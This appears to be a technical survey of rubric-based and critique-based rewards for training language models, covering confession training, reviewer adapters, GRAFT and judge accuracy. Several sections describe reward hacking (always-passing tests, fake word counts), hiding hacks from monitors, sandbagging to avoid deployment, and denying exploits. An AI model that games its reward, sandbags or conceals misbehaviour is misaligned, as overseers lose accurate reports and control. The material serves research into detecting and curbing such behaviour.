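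On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Error messages alone did not produce this gain. In a separate test, a policy that learned only from the environment's output reached 39.9%, one that learned only from its own successful solutions reached 42.6%, and one that learned from both reached 48.3%. The method also depends on the policy understanding the feedback. SDPO's advantage shrank with smaller models, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

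Even a large model may gain nothing from feedback. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports results for a version of the method with a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, which tests how well models write fast code for graphics processors. The model succeeded 26.3% of the time with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it. The results with feedback varied by 8.6 points, so it is safer to conclude that feedback did not help than that it did harm. The rewards in this setting were already dense, which may have left less for the feedback to add.

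There is also a theoretical problem. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that a policy can get worse by moving toward a better teacher. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The policy picks them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, for an average of 0.40. The teacher, which has read the feedback, picks them 45%, 5% and 50% of the time, for an average of 0.475. The two differ most on the answer worth 0.5, so a small step that reduces the mismatch mostly takes probability away from that answer. Much of that probability goes to the answer worth 0, so the policy moves to about 13%, 52% and 35%, and its average falls to 0.39.

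Matching the teacher fully would repair the damage in this example, but in practice the teacher changes as training continues. The paper proposes a different training objective, DistIL, which guarantees improvement under certain assumptions and generally outperformed SDPO in its experiments.

Critiques can also improve a system without changing the model. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that rewrites a system's prompts. The method runs the system on a few tasks and collects the scores and any text the evaluator produced, such as compiler errors or a list of failed criteria. A language model reads these and revises one of the prompts, and GEPA keeps the revision only if it raises the average score on those tasks. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer attempts.

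GEPA writes its lessons in plain language. Its prompt for a system that searches for documents in two stages includes advice to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the next query should name the region. A developer can read and change that advice, but can't do the same with an adjustment to billions of weights. The critique only suggests changes, though, and GEPA uses a score to choose which ones to keep.

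### Where the parts are merged

Most rubric training adds up the judge's verdicts, so the policy learns only from the sum, though the developer can still read the separate verdicts in a log. Other methods keep the verdicts separate until training updates the model's weights.

| Method | What the judge or environment produces | What the policy learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rubric, Gunjal and colleagues | A yes or no for each criterion | One number for the whole answer |
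| Implicit rubric, Gunjal and colleagues | One rating | One number for the whole answer |
| Self-distillation, Song and colleagues | A critique and a verdict | A revised answer with one number |
| Feedback modeling, Song and colleagues | A critique and a verdict | The text of the critique, plus the verdict |
| SDPO, Hübotter and colleagues | Error messages or successful solutions | A separate number for each token |

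*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a single score for a whole solution misjudges its steps. A judge checked every step in about 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Half of the solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. In total, 18.2% of the steps in those solutions were wrong, and training on that score would have reinforced them. It would also have penalized the correct steps in solutions with a wrong answer, which made up 49.9% of the steps in those solutions.

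Their remedy ties each criterion to the step it concerns. The judge reports whether the solution meets the criterion and in which step, and the method compares the result with the same-numbered step in other solutions to the problem. Each token then receives

$$\hat{A}^{(t)} = A_{\text{outcome}} + \tilde{r}^{(t)}$$

where $A_{\text{outcome}}$ is the usual GRPO number, almost entirely for the final answer, and $\tilde{r}^{(t)}$ is the rubric result for the step that contains token $t$. Suppose a solution ends in a wrong answer and gets −0.8. A sound second step worth +1.0 ends up at +0.2, so training reinforces it slightly. A faulty fourth step worth −1.2 ends up at −2.0.

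Compared with a summed rubric, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2025, the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, and pointless rechecking, a way of gaming the summed rubric, became less common. One weakness is that the method compares steps by number, and the third step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the third step of another.

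Other methods attach criteria to smaller pieces of text. For questions about images, *V-Rubrics* (2026) assigns the result for each criterion to the part of the response that supports the judge's decision. *CoRT* rescores the same response under altered conditions to decide how much credit each token should get.

Some methods use separate criteria but still produce a single score. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* describes giving more weight to the criteria on which the policy's current answers differ, since a criterion that every answer meets cannot separate good attempts from bad ones. Ordinary rubric training took 2.5 to 4 times as many steps to reach the same performance. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), the system takes a high-scoring answer, finds the criteria it still fails, and uses them to guide another attempt.

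Merging the parts of a judgment into one number keeps some of the benefit. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged their per-token numbers into one number per answer, the policy did worse than with separate numbers but better than with GRPO. The feedback had made even the single number more informative, and giving each token its own number improved the policy further.

### What it costs

The practical objection is the extra work of writing criteria and checking answers against them. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a typical setup, which calls the judge once for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 criteria and 16 answers per prompt. At one call per criterion for each answer, those numbers would require 112 to 320 calls per prompt, compared with 16 if the judge gave each answer a single rating.

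Checking all the criteria in one call removes most of this multiplication. The judge in *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to judge from a model four times as large, does this. SDPO needs no judge when a compiler or a test supplies the feedback, and rereading an answer takes much less time than generating a new one.

Language models can also write the criteria. In the HealthBench experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as human-written ones, scoring 35.9% against 34.8%. That method still needs someone to supply the reference answers. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues start from existing preference data instead. They show a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and ask for the criteria that explain the difference. The model then judges the pair using its own rubric, and the researchers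 discard the rubric if it leads to the wrong choice. They use the remaining examples to train a second model to write rubrics for new prompts, and they train a judge to apply them.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.1 across a set of reward-model benchmarks, against 61.7 for the best earlier judge of similar size. The same base model averaged 57.7 when it was only prompted to write a rubric and then judge, so the gain came from the training, not from having a rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the average to 74.8 with a system called Rubric-ARM. It trains the judge with the rubric writer fixed, then trains the writer with the judge fixed, and repeats. The writer earns a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer and 0 otherwise.

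Generated rubrics can mislead a judge. *C2* (2026) trains the judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading before using it, and to decide without the rubric if it looks misleading.

These systems make criteria affordable to produce, but they select the ones that lead to the right verdict. Neither the filter in OpenRubrics nor the reward in Rubric-ARM tests whether a criterion is the reason people preferred one answer. If raters chose an answer for its accuracy and it was also longer, a rubric that rewards length will pass.

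## The case for keeping explanations out of the reward

Selecting rubrics by their verdicts can favor the wrong reasons. Supporters of the third position expect the same problem with any explanation that affects the policy's reward, so they would collect explanations through a separate channel that never changes the reward for the behavior being explained.

Suppose a policy can't solve a programming problem, so it writes code that returns the expected answers to the known tests and adds the comment "only works on the test inputs". If the judge marks down answers with comments like this, the policy could raise its score by solving the problem or by leaving out the comment, and leaving out the comment is far easier. The developer would lose the evidence and still have the bad code. Researchers have seen this happen when they penalized models for what they wrote in their reasoning.

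### A second output with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method built on this separation. The policy first answers the user as usual, and that answer earns a reward for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on. A system message then prompts the policy for a second output, called a confession. The confession must list every instruction, constraint and objective the answer should have satisfied, including implicit ones, analyze whether the answer satisfied each, and list any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

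A separate reward model scores the confession on whether it has a complete list, gives an accurate analysis, and covers the uncertainties. This score applies only to the confession. If the policy cheated and the first judge didn't notice, the answer keeps its full reward, and an accurate account of the cheating earns a second one. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where the culprit can turn itself in and keep the proceeds.

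The confession judge doesn't need advance labels showing whether an answer broke a rule. If developers had those labels, they could simply penalize the violations. Because the method works without them, developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special ones to elicit misbehavior from the policy.

### Why the truth might score better

The confession judge makes mistakes too, so the policy might learn to deceive it as well. Barak and colleagues argue that this is less likely because telling the truth about a hack is easier than solving the original problem. In their example, a policy faces a hard coding task where a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training favors the hack. The policy then has to write a confession, and a denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. If the judge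 accepts a truthful admission with probability $q$, the expected rewards are

$$E[\text{deny}] = 0.5, \qquad E[\text{admit}] = q$$

so admitting pays better whenever $q$ is above 0.5. That should often be easy to achieve. The policy can point to the line of code that defeats the tests, and the judge has to check only that line instead of searching the whole program for faults. Both judges are equally easy to fool in this example, but honesty is a poor strategy for the answer and a good one for the confession.

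The argument depends on keeping the answer reward and the confession reward separate. Suppose a model has earned an answer reward of 1 through a hack, and admitting the hack would cancel that reward. Denying the hack would then earn 1.5 on average (1 for the answer and 0.5 for the confession), while admitting it would earn at most 1.

It also depends on the judge catching a fair share of denials. In the discussion of the post by Barak and colleagues, a critic describes a case where this would fail. An AI does something wrong that a person would hardly notice, such as tampering with a measurement. When asked to confess, it reports what a person would have concluded from evidence that is easy to check. Verifying that report is as hard as verifying the original answer.

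The same discussion gives a numerical example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering unaided and a 5% chance of misunderstanding a truthful account of it. Leaving the tampering out then succeeds 99.9% of the time and admitting it 95% of the time, so the confession with the highest expected reward mentions a few trivial faults and omits the serious one. The OpenAI team replied that it was exploring a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering, and judges with more computing time than the policy. With these numbers, the penalty would have to exceed 49 times the normal reward before admitting the tampering had the higher expected reward.

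### What happened in testing

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to write confessions and tested it in situations meant to provoke hallucination, broken instructions, hacking and scheming. Averaged across the tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers. The share of misbehavior that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake that the model had not noticed.

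It is less clear how much the training contributed. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without it, and they found no deliberate omissions when they examined the untrained model's failures. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to name the objective its answer had failed as a result and less likely to say it was unsure. This looks more like an increase in thoroughness than in honesty, but it makes confessions more useful for finding faults.

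The best evidence for the theory comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. The tasks specified the number of words in each sentence. One asked for a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the policy learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failed answers. Yet the share of failures the policy reported in its confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the same judge scored the confessions. OpenAI did not run the same training without the confession reward, so some of this improvement might have happened anyway.

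An independent researcher repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with Qwen3-8B. Over 100 training steps, the model's confessions became more honest, although only 3 to 10% of its answers met the word counts exactly. This supports the basic result but not the claim about weak judges, because a program scored the confessions by counting words. The prompt also asked for word counts in parentheses, because the researcher could not get the model to discover this trick by itself.

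The reproduction tested the model's confessions under different system prompts. They stayed honest when the prompt described a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against a score. When the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures. In a separate test of models without confession training, prompting them to number every word before confessing removed most of the false claims. Those models had apparently failed to check their work rather than lied about it.

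Confession training did worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In the test scenario, developers will not deploy the model if it scores above 50%. The model was less likely to confess fully after training than before. In most of the failures that Barak and colleagues inspected, it confessed to submitting wrong answers but left out that it did so to avoid scoring above 50%. A developer who reads such a confession learns what the model did but not why, and might try to train it on material it has already learned.

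Confessions are also limited by their fixed structure. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer developers' questions honestly and still say nothing about "questions we did not know to ask for". A chain of thought is more likely to reveal an unexpected problem because nobody has set its topics in advance. In many of the team's preliminary comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, but those tests mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which confessions are not designed to report. Unlike chain-of-thought monitoring, confessions still work when a model answers without a chain of thought.

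### A reviewer in separate weights

Confession training has separate rewards, but it changes the same weights that produce the answers, so learning to confess could affect the answers in unintended ways. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts the reviewer in an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer. Neither the user nor the main model sees the review. Developers can make this reviewer as suspicious as they like without making the main model's answers worse.

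The researchers tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to exploit invented biases in its reward model and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, the model never admitted to an exploit when asked to review its own answers. With the adapter, the best version caught 96.6% of the answers that contained an exploit and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama model reading the same answers caught only 46.1%, but it had no training as a reviewer, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of having a model review itself. The reviews themselves are better evidence. In one, the model admitted to including a country's population because the reward model favored such details, a rule that an outside reviewer would have had little reason to suspect.

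### Learning the hack in removable weights

A developer may want to use a monitor's findings during training without rewarding the policy for evading the monitor. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called GRAFT. It uses the monitor's flag to determine which weights an answer updates, and leaves the answer's reward unchanged.

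GRAFT adds two adapters to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The "retain" adapter is for wanted behavior and the "forget" adapter is for unwanted behavior. The policy writes its answers with both switched on, and hacks earn their usual reward. If the monitor flags an answer, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength. If it doesn't, both adapters learn. The policy also trains with the retain adapter alone, usually on separate tasks that offer no chance to hack, which the paper calls the anchor environment. Leaving out a scaling factor, the updates to the two adapters follow these gradients:

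$$g_{\text{retain}} = \nabla_{\theta_R}\big[L_{\text{unflagged}} + L_{\text{anchor}}\big], \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \nabla_{\theta_F}\big[L_{\text{unflagged}} + 2L_{\text{flagged}}\big]$$

Each $L$ is the training loss on one set of answers, and $\theta_R$ and $\theta_F$ are the weights of the two adapters. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returned a solution and a test, and earned full reward if its solution passed its own test. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, removing the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the tests that always pass.

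Without intervention, the policy used such tests in most of its answers. When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the policy stopped using them and removed the rule in about 26% of answers. The monitor could not detect this, so a developer relying on the monitor might have concluded that the policy no longer cheated. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

Under GRAFT, the policy cheated openly during training, with always-passing tests in up to 38% of its answers. Once the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the policy's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both adapters learned from every answer and the researchers deleted one, the policy still cheated about 22% of the time, so deleting an adapter does not explain the result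 by itself.

This also stopped the cheating that the monitor could not see, which is surprising because the retain adapter learns from every unflagged answer, including undetected hacks. Ward and colleagues suggest that undetected hacks never became common in this experiment because a policy that already earns full reward with one hack gains little from discovering another. In some of the paper's other experiments, undetected hacks did appear throughout training, and the evidence on why the retain adapter learned so little from them is weak.

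Six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model show the same contrast more simply. In one, the policy answers questions such as what color a banana is, and earns a small bonus for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor misses "indeed". When flagged answers were penalized, the policy learned to say "indeed" consistently. GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method across the six environments, but here it was not fully separate from the reward, because the researchers had no suitable hack-free tasks and trained the retain adapter partly on the same tasks with a penalty for flagged answers.

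A larger experiment used Qwen3-32B and recordings of other models doing coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and the researchers labeled only a fifth of the hacks. When a prompt told the finished models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did. A model trained on data with every hack removed cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods had low cheating rates and the comparison was unclear. Each result came from a single training run, and a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is also failing to follow instructions.

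Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as limited to small models and simple monitors. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors followed fixed rules with simple blind spots, and a language model acting as monitor might behave differently. The researchers also chose settings where penalties were known to fail, so the experiments do not show how often penalties fail in practice. Policies trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than those trained with penalties, and the method can fail completely if the policy produces only hacks, because there is then no good behavior to reinforce. The researchers therefore present the choice as a trade-off between better learning and the risk of teaching evasion, and suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some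 for penalties and others for routing.

### The use of an unrewarded explanation

An explanation that never affects the reward does not improve the policy by itself. In the word-count experiment, the policy became more honest about its hacks while training continued to reward them. If the medical chatbot leaves out the ibuprofen warning and then confesses that it did so to stay under 150 words, the answer keeps its reward, and the next user doesn't get the warning either. OpenAI accepts this point and describes confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis.

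Supporters reply that people can use the explanation to fix training. Unlike the checklist, the confession explains why the warning is missing, so the developer can delete the word limit and train again. This changes the reward for every answer, whether or not the policy confessed, so it doesn't directly teach the policy to stay silent. Confessions can also reveal faults in the training setup. A developer who reads many admissions about false word counts can replace the judge with a program that counts words. The sandbagging result is a reason to test the stated cause before acting on it.

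Using explanations to choose between models still creates some pressure against honest explanations. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, warns that confessions may lose their effectiveness if developers use them to train away bad behavior, because a dishonest model can pass as easily as a good one.

A test can be more useful as a separate check after training than as a penalty during it. Suppose a team can try 100 training methods, of which 10 would produce a trustworthy model. A test passes 90% of trustworthy models and 10% of the others. If the team trains each model without using the test and then discards those that fail, 9 trustworthy and 9 untrustworthy models remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. If the team instead penalizes failing the test during training, and the untrustworthy models can easily learn to pass, all 100 pass and the chance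 is 10%.

The calculation assumes that each method is a fresh attempt, but this is seldom true in real development. A team that keeps adjusting one method until its confessions look clean is also optimizing against the confessions, though in far fewer steps than a training algorithm.

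## Whether judging in parts makes verdicts more accurate

Advocates of decomposed feedback expect a judge to answer ten small questions more accurately than one large one. But the judge can get small questions wrong too, and how much those errors affect the verdict depends on how the answers are combined.

### How errors add up

Suppose a judge checks an answer against ten criteria and passes it only if all ten hold. The judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that all ten checks are right is

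$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

An answer that meets every criterion fails if the judge gets even one check wrong, so the judge rejects about 40% of perfect answers. It is much less likely to pass a faulty answer. An answer with exactly one fault passes only if the judge misses that fault and gets the other nine checks right, which happens about 3% of the time. This strict rule may suit a safety check, where a false alarm does little harm. But a developer who wants to reject no more than 5% of perfect answers needs a judge that is right about each criterion 99.5% of the time.

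Averaging is more forgiving, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Let the error on a criterion be the judge's mark minus the correct mark. Suppose these errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors on any two criteria have correlation $\rho$. The error in the average of $n$ criteria then has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

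If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance is inversely proportional to $n$. If $\rho$ is positive, the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, no matter how many criteria the rubric has. For the judge that is right 95% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction, $\sigma^2$ is 0.05. Averaging ten criteria with independent errors leaves a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging a hundred leaves 0.02. With a correlation of 0.3, the figures are 0.14 and 0.12, so the ninety extra criteria barely reduce the error.

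Errors become correlated if, for example, a judge likes the opening of an answer and then marks the rest generously. Under the strict rule, this correlation helps. If the ten checks always went wrong together, the judge would get all ten right 95% of the time, compared with 60% if the errors were independent.

Averaging also can't remove a consistent bias. The judge in Zhu's experiment, for example, was lenient and accepted about a tenth of the absent items. If an answer lacks half the items on a checklist, that leniency adds about five points out of 100 to its score on average, whether the checklist has ten items or a thousand.

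None of this shows whether a single overall judgment would be better. That depends on how often the judge gets the overall question right, which only experiments can measure.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

Zhang (2026) compared four judge designs in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. An incomplete candidate counted as partly supported. The first design assessed the candidate as a whole against a short rubric that named correctness and completeness. The second split the candidate into claims and checked each against the reference. The third split the reference into claims and checked whether the candidate covered each one. The fourth combined the second and third.

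Each dataset had 200 questions with two candidates each, one of them a copy of the reference. On ASQA, whose questions have several answers depending on how they are read, the other candidate gave only half of the answers. On TruthfulQA, the other candidate was usually a popular misconception. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What the judge split | ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | ASQA, GPT-4.1 | ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | TruthfulQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite |
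|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 |
| The candidate | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| The reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| Both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 |

On ASQA, judging the candidate whole scored 7.25 to 15.5 points higher than splitting it into claims, across four judges (Zhang tested the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on only these two designs). Splitting the candidate makes omissions easy to miss because a list of the claims in an answer doesn't include the missing ones. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, but 87% when it split the reference. Similarly, if every sentence in ibuprofen answer B is true, a judge that checks them one by one would have no reason to notice the absent warning. In a smaller test, telling the judge to consider completeness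 did not close the gap.

TruthfulQA has the opposite kind of error, misconceptions that contradict the reference. Zhang hypothesizes that checking an answer claim by claim may help the judge find the contradiction. The advantage over judging the answer as a whole was statistically clear for only two of the four judges.

A rubric resembles a split reference because it lists what a good answer should contain. It can therefore catch the missing ibuprofen warning, but it may miss errors that an answer adds. If answer A met all five criteria and also recommended a dangerous dose, no criterion would cover the mistake. Splitting the answer as well as the reference might catch such errors, but on ASQA this was less accurate than splitting the reference alone and used 71 to 74% more tokens than judging the answer whole.

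The ranking also depends on whether a correct but incomplete answer should pass, so a developer has to decide that before choosing what to split. Zhang labeled 60 of the cases by hand and accepted nine of the ten incomplete ASQA answers as fully supported. One correctly gave December 6, 1865 as the date the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified but left out its passage by Congress, which the reference also covered. By these labels, splitting the candidate ranked first for all three judges and splitting the reference ranked last, though the gaps were only one to four cases.

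### One criterion at a time or all at once

A developer using a rubric can ask the judge about every criterion in one call or make a separate call for each. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with a single overall rating. It measures agreement between the judge and human raters with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if they put every pair of answers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The table shows the results for instruction following, where the criteria are yes-or-no questions about whether an answer did what the user asked.

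| How the judge worked | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| All criteria in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| One criterion per call | 0.464 | 0.445 |

When the judges answered all the questions together, they leaned heavily toward "yes". Averaging cannot remove this kind of shared error, but separate calls produced answers distributed more like people's. The overall rating's lead is harder to interpret because the researchers compared overall ratings with people's overall ratings, and answers on each criterion with people's answers on that criterion. The first row of the table therefore uses a different basis for comparison from the other two.

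Results on student essays were mixed. For one essay topic, the overall rubric involved weighing many qualities in complicated ways. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.437 on the overall rating and between 0.362 and 0.497 on criteria such as organization and word choice, which it judged in separate calls. For another topic with a simpler overall rubric, agreement was 0.695 overall and between 0.627 and 0.673 on the criteria. Splitting seems to help more when the overall question is complicated. Adding context and three example essays raised GPT-4o's agreement on every criterion, so some of the advantage attributed to splitting may come from the clearer instructions that often accompany it.

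Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested single criteria more directly. Their benchmark has 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a model's response, one criterion and a label for whether the response meets it. On a subset, they varied the number of criteria per call and whether the judge wrote out its reasoning first. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%.

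| How the judge worked | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion per call, no reasoning | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion per call, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Separate calls and reasoning each helped, and together they added 16 to 19 points. They also made the choice of judge matter less. When three judges scored the same set of responses from another benchmark, the scores they gave ranged from 55% to 80% when they judged whole checklists without reasoning, and from 62% to 74% when they used separate calls and reasoning.

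The advantage of separate calls is probably smaller in ordinary use than on the benchmark. Pan and colleagues had four models judge whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, so the benchmark contains only criteria that models dispute when they judge a whole checklist at once. Models then reconsidered these criteria to produce the labels, and people agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about difficult criteria than about how often models make mistakes on a typical checklist.

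Separate calls for each criterion cost more, though the increase can be modest. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three language models both ways on fairly short texts, and separate calls cost about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. The extra cost is likely to be higher for long outputs, because the judge has to reread them for every criterion.

### Long outputs from agents

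Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built the benchmark RuVerBench from AI agents' research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and records of their coding sessions, which average 49,400. Checking ten criteria in separate calls on a coding record of average length means reading nearly half a million tokens. Each of the benchmark's 2,458 cases pairs one output with one criterion. Two groups of people independently labeled every case, then resolved their disagreements.

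The best judges were about as accurate as the human groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7 on research reports, where the human groups averaged 94.5 against the final labels, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on coding sessions, where they averaged 90.5. That is strong for a single check, but errors accumulate over many checks. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right 89.4% of the time would get ten checks in a row right only about a third of the time.

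On coding sessions, accuracy fell for every model tested when a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes were small and went both ways. The evidence for a coding criterion may be scattered across many tool calls, edits and failed attempts, and a judge with several criteria has to search the whole record for each one. In one condensed example, a criterion asked whether the assistant avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to paste a secret key but described the hidden rule when explaining why. The judge noticed the refusal and passed the response.

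Peng and colleagues found that judges commonly accepted partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion, or added requirements that the criterion did not contain. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding sessions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Majority voting over repeated judgments from the same model helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. Voting reduces the effect of random variation in a judge's answers but does not correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

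### When criteria conflict

A judge can assess every criterion correctly and still have no basis for choosing a winner. Take two of the criteria from the ibuprofen example, and suppose the rubric gives no weights. Answer A has the drug warning but is too long, and answer B is short enough but has no warning. If the warning has weight $w$ and the length limit has weight $1-w$, the difference between their scores is

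$$S(A) - S(B) = w - (1-w) = 2w - 1$$

Answer A wins if $w$ is above 0.5, and B wins if it is below. Most doctors would put $w$ close to 1, but a judge biased toward short answers could choose B without contradicting the rubric. Either way, the judge has supplied a weight that the developer didn't specify.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this silent value completion, meaning that the judge names a winner without stating the trade-off needed to reach it. They consider a rubric to support a winner only if that answer wins under every weighting the rubric allows. The developer can meet this test without fixing an exact weight. If the rubric gives the warning at least 60% of the weight, $2w-1$ is always at least 0.2, so A wins.

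To separate this problem from errors in reading, Pan and colleagues gave six open models the correct result for each of five criteria and a rule for combining them. An answer won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on some criterion, the model had to report the comparison as undetermined. The prompt forbade inventing weights or counting which answer won more criteria. With reasoning switched off, all six models correctly judged every case without a conflict, but they named a winner in 9 to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and all of those choices followed the forbidden majority rule.

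Reasoning almost eliminated these violations, with only two in 9,720 judgments on a related test. But it could not make up for a trade-off missing from the rubric. GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 pairs of answers with conflicting strengths, in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. With no trade-off specified, it named one in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it mentioned no trade-off. The two conditions also used different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

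Even with a stated rule, people can disagree about the criteria. In the MultiPref dataset, people compared pairs of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then gave an overall preference. When Pan and colleagues applied their rule to each person's own judgments of the criteria, the result contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of three other people's judgments instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. For subjective qualities, splitting the judgment may just move the disagreement from the verdict to the criteria.

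A developer can settle more cases by specifying even roughly how much each criterion counts, at some risk of error. On another dataset with four criteria, the rule without weights produced a winner in 78.0% of comparisons. Requiring each criterion to carry between 20 and 40% of the weight raised this to 80.5%. The verdicts contradicted people's overall choice in 0.9% of the cases already settled without weights and in 3.9% of the newly settled ones. A developer could use the 3.9% figure to decide whether to accept the new verdicts or have a person review them.

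A judge that gives one overall rating also has to weigh the criteria against each other when they conflict. It may weigh them as people would, which could explain why Gunjal and colleagues got better results from a judge that saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating than from a weighted sum. But a developer who sees only the rating cannot tell how the judge weighed the criteria, or whether it weighed them the same way for the next answer.

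### Agreement among judges

Developers often use several judges and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a rubric is unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether fixing the unclear parts makes verdicts more accurate. They broke rubrics into smaller criteria, found the ones on which a panel of five judges disagreed most often, and had a language model rewrite those without using human labels.

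On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the rewriting made the judges agree more with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Agreement with the experts did not improve (Kendall's tau was 0.501 before and 0.494 after). On sets of medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly changed.

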